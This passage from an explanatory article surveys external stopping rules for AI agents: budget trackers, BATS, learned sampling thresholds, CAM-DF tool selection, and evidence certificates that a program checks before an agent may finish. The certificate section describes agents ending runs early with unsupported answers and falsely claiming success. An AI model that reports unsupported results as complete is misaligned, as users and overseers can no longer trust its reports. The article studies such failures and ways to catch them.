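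The earlier growth in the longest turns also seems to have had causes other than training. Their length rose smoothly across model releases, but it should have jumped with each release if new models had been solely responsible. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks and that the product improved. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works, so a long run is weak evidence about the reward that trained the model.

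## Do stopping rules outside the model work better?

The harness affects how long an agent works, so developers don't have to retrain the model to change when it stops. They can leave the decision to the model but give it better information, as when the ImpasseBench monitor reminded the agent of the evidence it had seen. Or they can build the decision into the harness, as in the experiment where it removed the search tool after five useless results in a row.

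The model has the whole run as context, so it may correctly treat an alarming error message as harmless. The harness can act only on what a developer programmed it to measure, but it applies its rule every time and can use data from many other runs. A mistake in the rule is therefore repeated across runs. For example, the five-result rule lowered success when sources recovered only after five failures.

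A stopping rule also has to match the error it is meant to correct. Ending runs sooner reduces over-persistence, and making an agent continue when it tries to finish reduces premature stopping, but each can make the other error more common.

### Telling an agent how much budget is left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web-search agents make good use of a larger budget. The agents had separate limits on web searches and on pages opened. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

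| Set-up | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget information | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | $0.052 |
| No budget information | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | $0.080 |
| No budget information | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | $0.099 |
| Budget tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | $0.068 |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck. The increase was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 22.8 searches per question to 29.9.

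The budget tracker leaves the model to decide when to stop. After every tool result, it adds a note stating how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The opening prompt also includes advice on how to use them. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should try three to five varied queries at once. Below 30%, it should make one focused query, and below 10% it should use a tool only if essential.

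With a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for each of three models on each of three sets of questions. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of the advice.

The gain was much larger for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of issues solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls stayed at about 46. Many runs were evidently close to the limit, so the tracker may have helped mainly by prompting the agent to submit its work in time. The benefit in web search would then be different, because the agent had plenty of budget left there.

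### Searching until the budget runs out

Liu and colleagues built a fuller method, BATS, around the tracker:

1. The model separates clues that can help find candidate answers from clues that can only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what it has tried.
2. When it proposes an answer, a second prompt asks a model to check every clue and then accept the answer, continue with the same approach or abandon it.
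3. After an accepted answer or an abandoned approach, the harness summarises the work and starts a new attempt.
4. When either tool's budget runs out, a model chooses among the accepted answers.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%, from 12.6% for the plain agent. It used 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent. The extra dollar raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points, so it was worth spending only if a correct answer was worth more than about $8. Running the plain agent several times and taking the most common answer was less accurate than BATS at a similar cost.

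BATS reduces premature stopping mostly by not letting the model decide when to stop. When the researchers ended each run at the first accepted answer, accuracy fell to 18.7%. But the full version will use its entire budget even on a question that has no answer. Someone has to set that budget in advance, and the method doesn't provide a way to choose its size.

### Learning a threshold while sampling

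Weitzman's rule balances gains against costs, but to use it, the searcher must know how the prizes are distributed. Kalayci and colleagues developed an algorithm for repeated answers to one prompt that instead learns its threshold from the score a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gives each answer.

If the scores follow an exponential distribution, in which high scores are increasingly rare, with mean μ, and each answer costs c, the best threshold is

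τ = μ × ln(μ/c).

With μ = 1 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 3.00. One answer in 20 exceeds it, so on average the search takes 20 answers and yields 3.00 after subtracting c for each answer. A program that overestimates the mean by 20% sets the threshold at 3.81. If it never corrected that estimate, on average it would take about 45 answers and yield only 2.55.

The algorithm adds a safety margin to its estimate so that a low early guess can't end the search too soon. The margin shrinks as scores accumulate, so the rule tends to search too long mainly at the start.

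The researchers prove a limit on how much this caution reduces expected earnings. For exponentially distributed scores with a mean at least 2.72 times the cost of an answer, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most one mean score, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound applies when the estimated range contains the true threshold throughout, which happens with a probability chosen in advance. It is not very informative for an easy search like the one above, where the best rule earns only three times the mean. It is more informative when the cost of an answer is very low, because the best possible earnings are then much larger.

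Real scores aren't exponential, and their scale varies between prompts. The practical version therefore fits a curve to the upper half of the scores for each prompt and estimates κ, the score that only 1% of the model's answers would beat. It then treats the chance that a user would accept an answer with score v as

min(1, 2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ)).

An answer that scores κ is treated as certain to be accepted, and one that scores one point lower has a 54% chance. The proof doesn't strictly cover this version, which uses a different fit and a simpler margin.

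In tests with 200 prompts and four models, the algorithm reached a target acceptance rate of 70% with roughly 10% fewer answers than generating a fixed number per prompt, and a target of 90% with roughly 30% fewer. The savings shrank near 100%, where the algorithm often reached the maximum number of answers. When both methods generated the same number of answers on average, the adaptive one found the better answer in just over 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting ties as half. It improves on a fixed number by stopping sooner on some prompts and continuing longer on others.

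The program needs a reliable reward model and a cost per answer relative to the value of an accepted one. Like Weitzman's rule, it assumes attempts are independent.

The rule's standard of quality is also a problem for hopeless tasks. Because κ comes from the model's own answers to the same prompt, the rule treats the best one as certain to be accepted, even when all of them are bad. The rule can detect when more sampling is unlikely to produce a better answer, but not when none of the answers is worth having.

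### Deciding which tools to provide

A harness can also limit effort before the agent starts. Each extra tool takes up context and may add expense or expose private data. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAM-DF, a program that takes a list of tools ranked by likely usefulness and sets how many of the top-ranked tools the agent gets. The payoff from a selection is 1 if it includes every tool the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, minus λ times the total cost of the selected tools in either case. The constant λ converts tool costs into units of task success.

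Suppose every tool costs 1, λ is 0.12 and the third tool completes the required set.

| Tools selected | Payoff if selection stops | Best payoff from adding more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.64 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.64 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | +0.12 |

A rule that looked only one tool ahead would select nothing, as in the file search where no single check seemed worthwhile. CAM-DF instead learns from the values in the last column. Each value's sign gives the correct decision, and its size determines how much a mistake counts in training. Stopping one tool short therefore counts about seven times as much as adding one unnecessary tool. On a new task, CAM-DF has no information about which tools are required, so it predicts the decision from the ranking scores, the costs and its position in the list.

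On 67 customer-service tasks with seven tools for looking up information, CAM-DF's average payoff was 0.400 at these prices, while the best possible stopping points would have averaged 0.513. A simple cut-off on the ranking score averaged 0.376, and the difference from CAM-DF could be due to chance. CAM-DF's advantage was clearer when tools were more expensive.

Feng and colleagues then ran an agent with the selected tools. It succeeded on 67% of tasks with an average of 4.4 tools, compared with 58% when it had all seven. This difference could also be due to chance, and it reversed when another model played the customer (63% with the selected tools, 66% with all seven). The agent made about seven calls per task either way, so CAM-DF gave it access to fewer unnecessary tools but didn't reduce the amount of work it did during a run.

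The experiment also shows that selecting too few tools is risky. When the researchers gave the agent only the required tools and then removed one, its success rate fell from 67% to 24%. When the model qwen-plus chose its own tools with the costs stated, it often left out a required one. It included every required tool in only 39% of tasks when all tools cost the same. This result came from a single untuned prompt, so better instructions might have helped.

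CAM-DF needs past tasks labeled with the tools they required. It kept its advantage when about 5% of those labels were wrong, but fell behind at about 10%. It also can't skip an expensive tool to reach a cheaper one further down the list, or revise its decision after the agent sees a tool's output.

### Requiring evidence before an agent can finish

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, lets the agent propose an ending but gives a program the power to refuse it. The agent has to submit a certificate that lists each answer, the tool results that support it and the calculation that produced it. The program then makes four checks:

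1. The certificate belongs to this task and matches the recorded tool results.
2. It contains every required answer and no forbidden extras.
3. Each cited result exists, came from a successful call and covers the right subject and dates.
4. Repeating the calculation gives the stated answer.

If the task is to find how much a shop's sales rose from March to April, for example, the agent must cite both monthly figures and the subtraction. A figure for another shop would fail the third check. After any failure, the program prompts the agent to continue and includes the reason for the failure.

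The first test used 48 artificial data tasks, each with one correct ending and eight faulty ones. The faults included a missing answer, evidence about the wrong subject, a hidden tool error, an altered value and a citation to a result that didn't exist. On the 36 tasks held back for testing, the program accepted all 36 correct endings and none of the 288 faulty ones. An existing checker accepted 252 of the faulty endings. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 of them, but rejected half of the correct endings.

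The comparison favours the program because the faults closely match its checks. The existing checker was also a weak baseline, since it accepted every faulty ending except those in which the agent was needlessly repeating a call.

The second test let agents continue after a refusal. In 66 runs that began with the work incomplete, 40 ended prematurely with unsupported answers under the existing checker and its controller, and none did under the new program. When another 66 runs that began with all the evidence in place are included, 97 of 132 runs finished with supported answers under the new program, compared with 92 under the existing checker and controller. Most of the runs that the new program kept from ending prematurely therefore still didn't succeed, although an open failure is usually better than a false claim of success. The checks added about 0.9 turns per run. They also cost about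 a quarter of a cent per run, or less than one cent for each premature ending avoided.

This method reduces premature stopping only when someone can specify in advance which answers, sources and calculations a task requires. That is feasible for a sales report but much harder for an open-ended bug fix. The program also can't verify that a recorded result is true. A refusal always means "continue", never "give up", so without a separate rule for hopeless tasks, the method could make over-persistence worse.

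### What a successful rule reveals about the model

If an outside rule improves stopping by using only what the agent has already seen, the run must have contained information useful for deciding when to stop. The evidence checks come close to this case because the program read the agent's own tool results, but it also had an exact list of requirements.

The budget tracker helped by giving the agent information it didn't have, which suggests that some of the bad stops came from missing information rather than from the model failing to use what it already had. The rules for sampling answers and selecting tools relied on a reward model and on labelled past tasks, so we can't infer much from their results about whether the model ignored its own evidence.

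Even when the model had the evidence, the success of an outside stopping rule doesn't show why the model failed to act on it. The rule can help whether the model misread the evidence, followed an instruction to finish, or acted on a habit from training.
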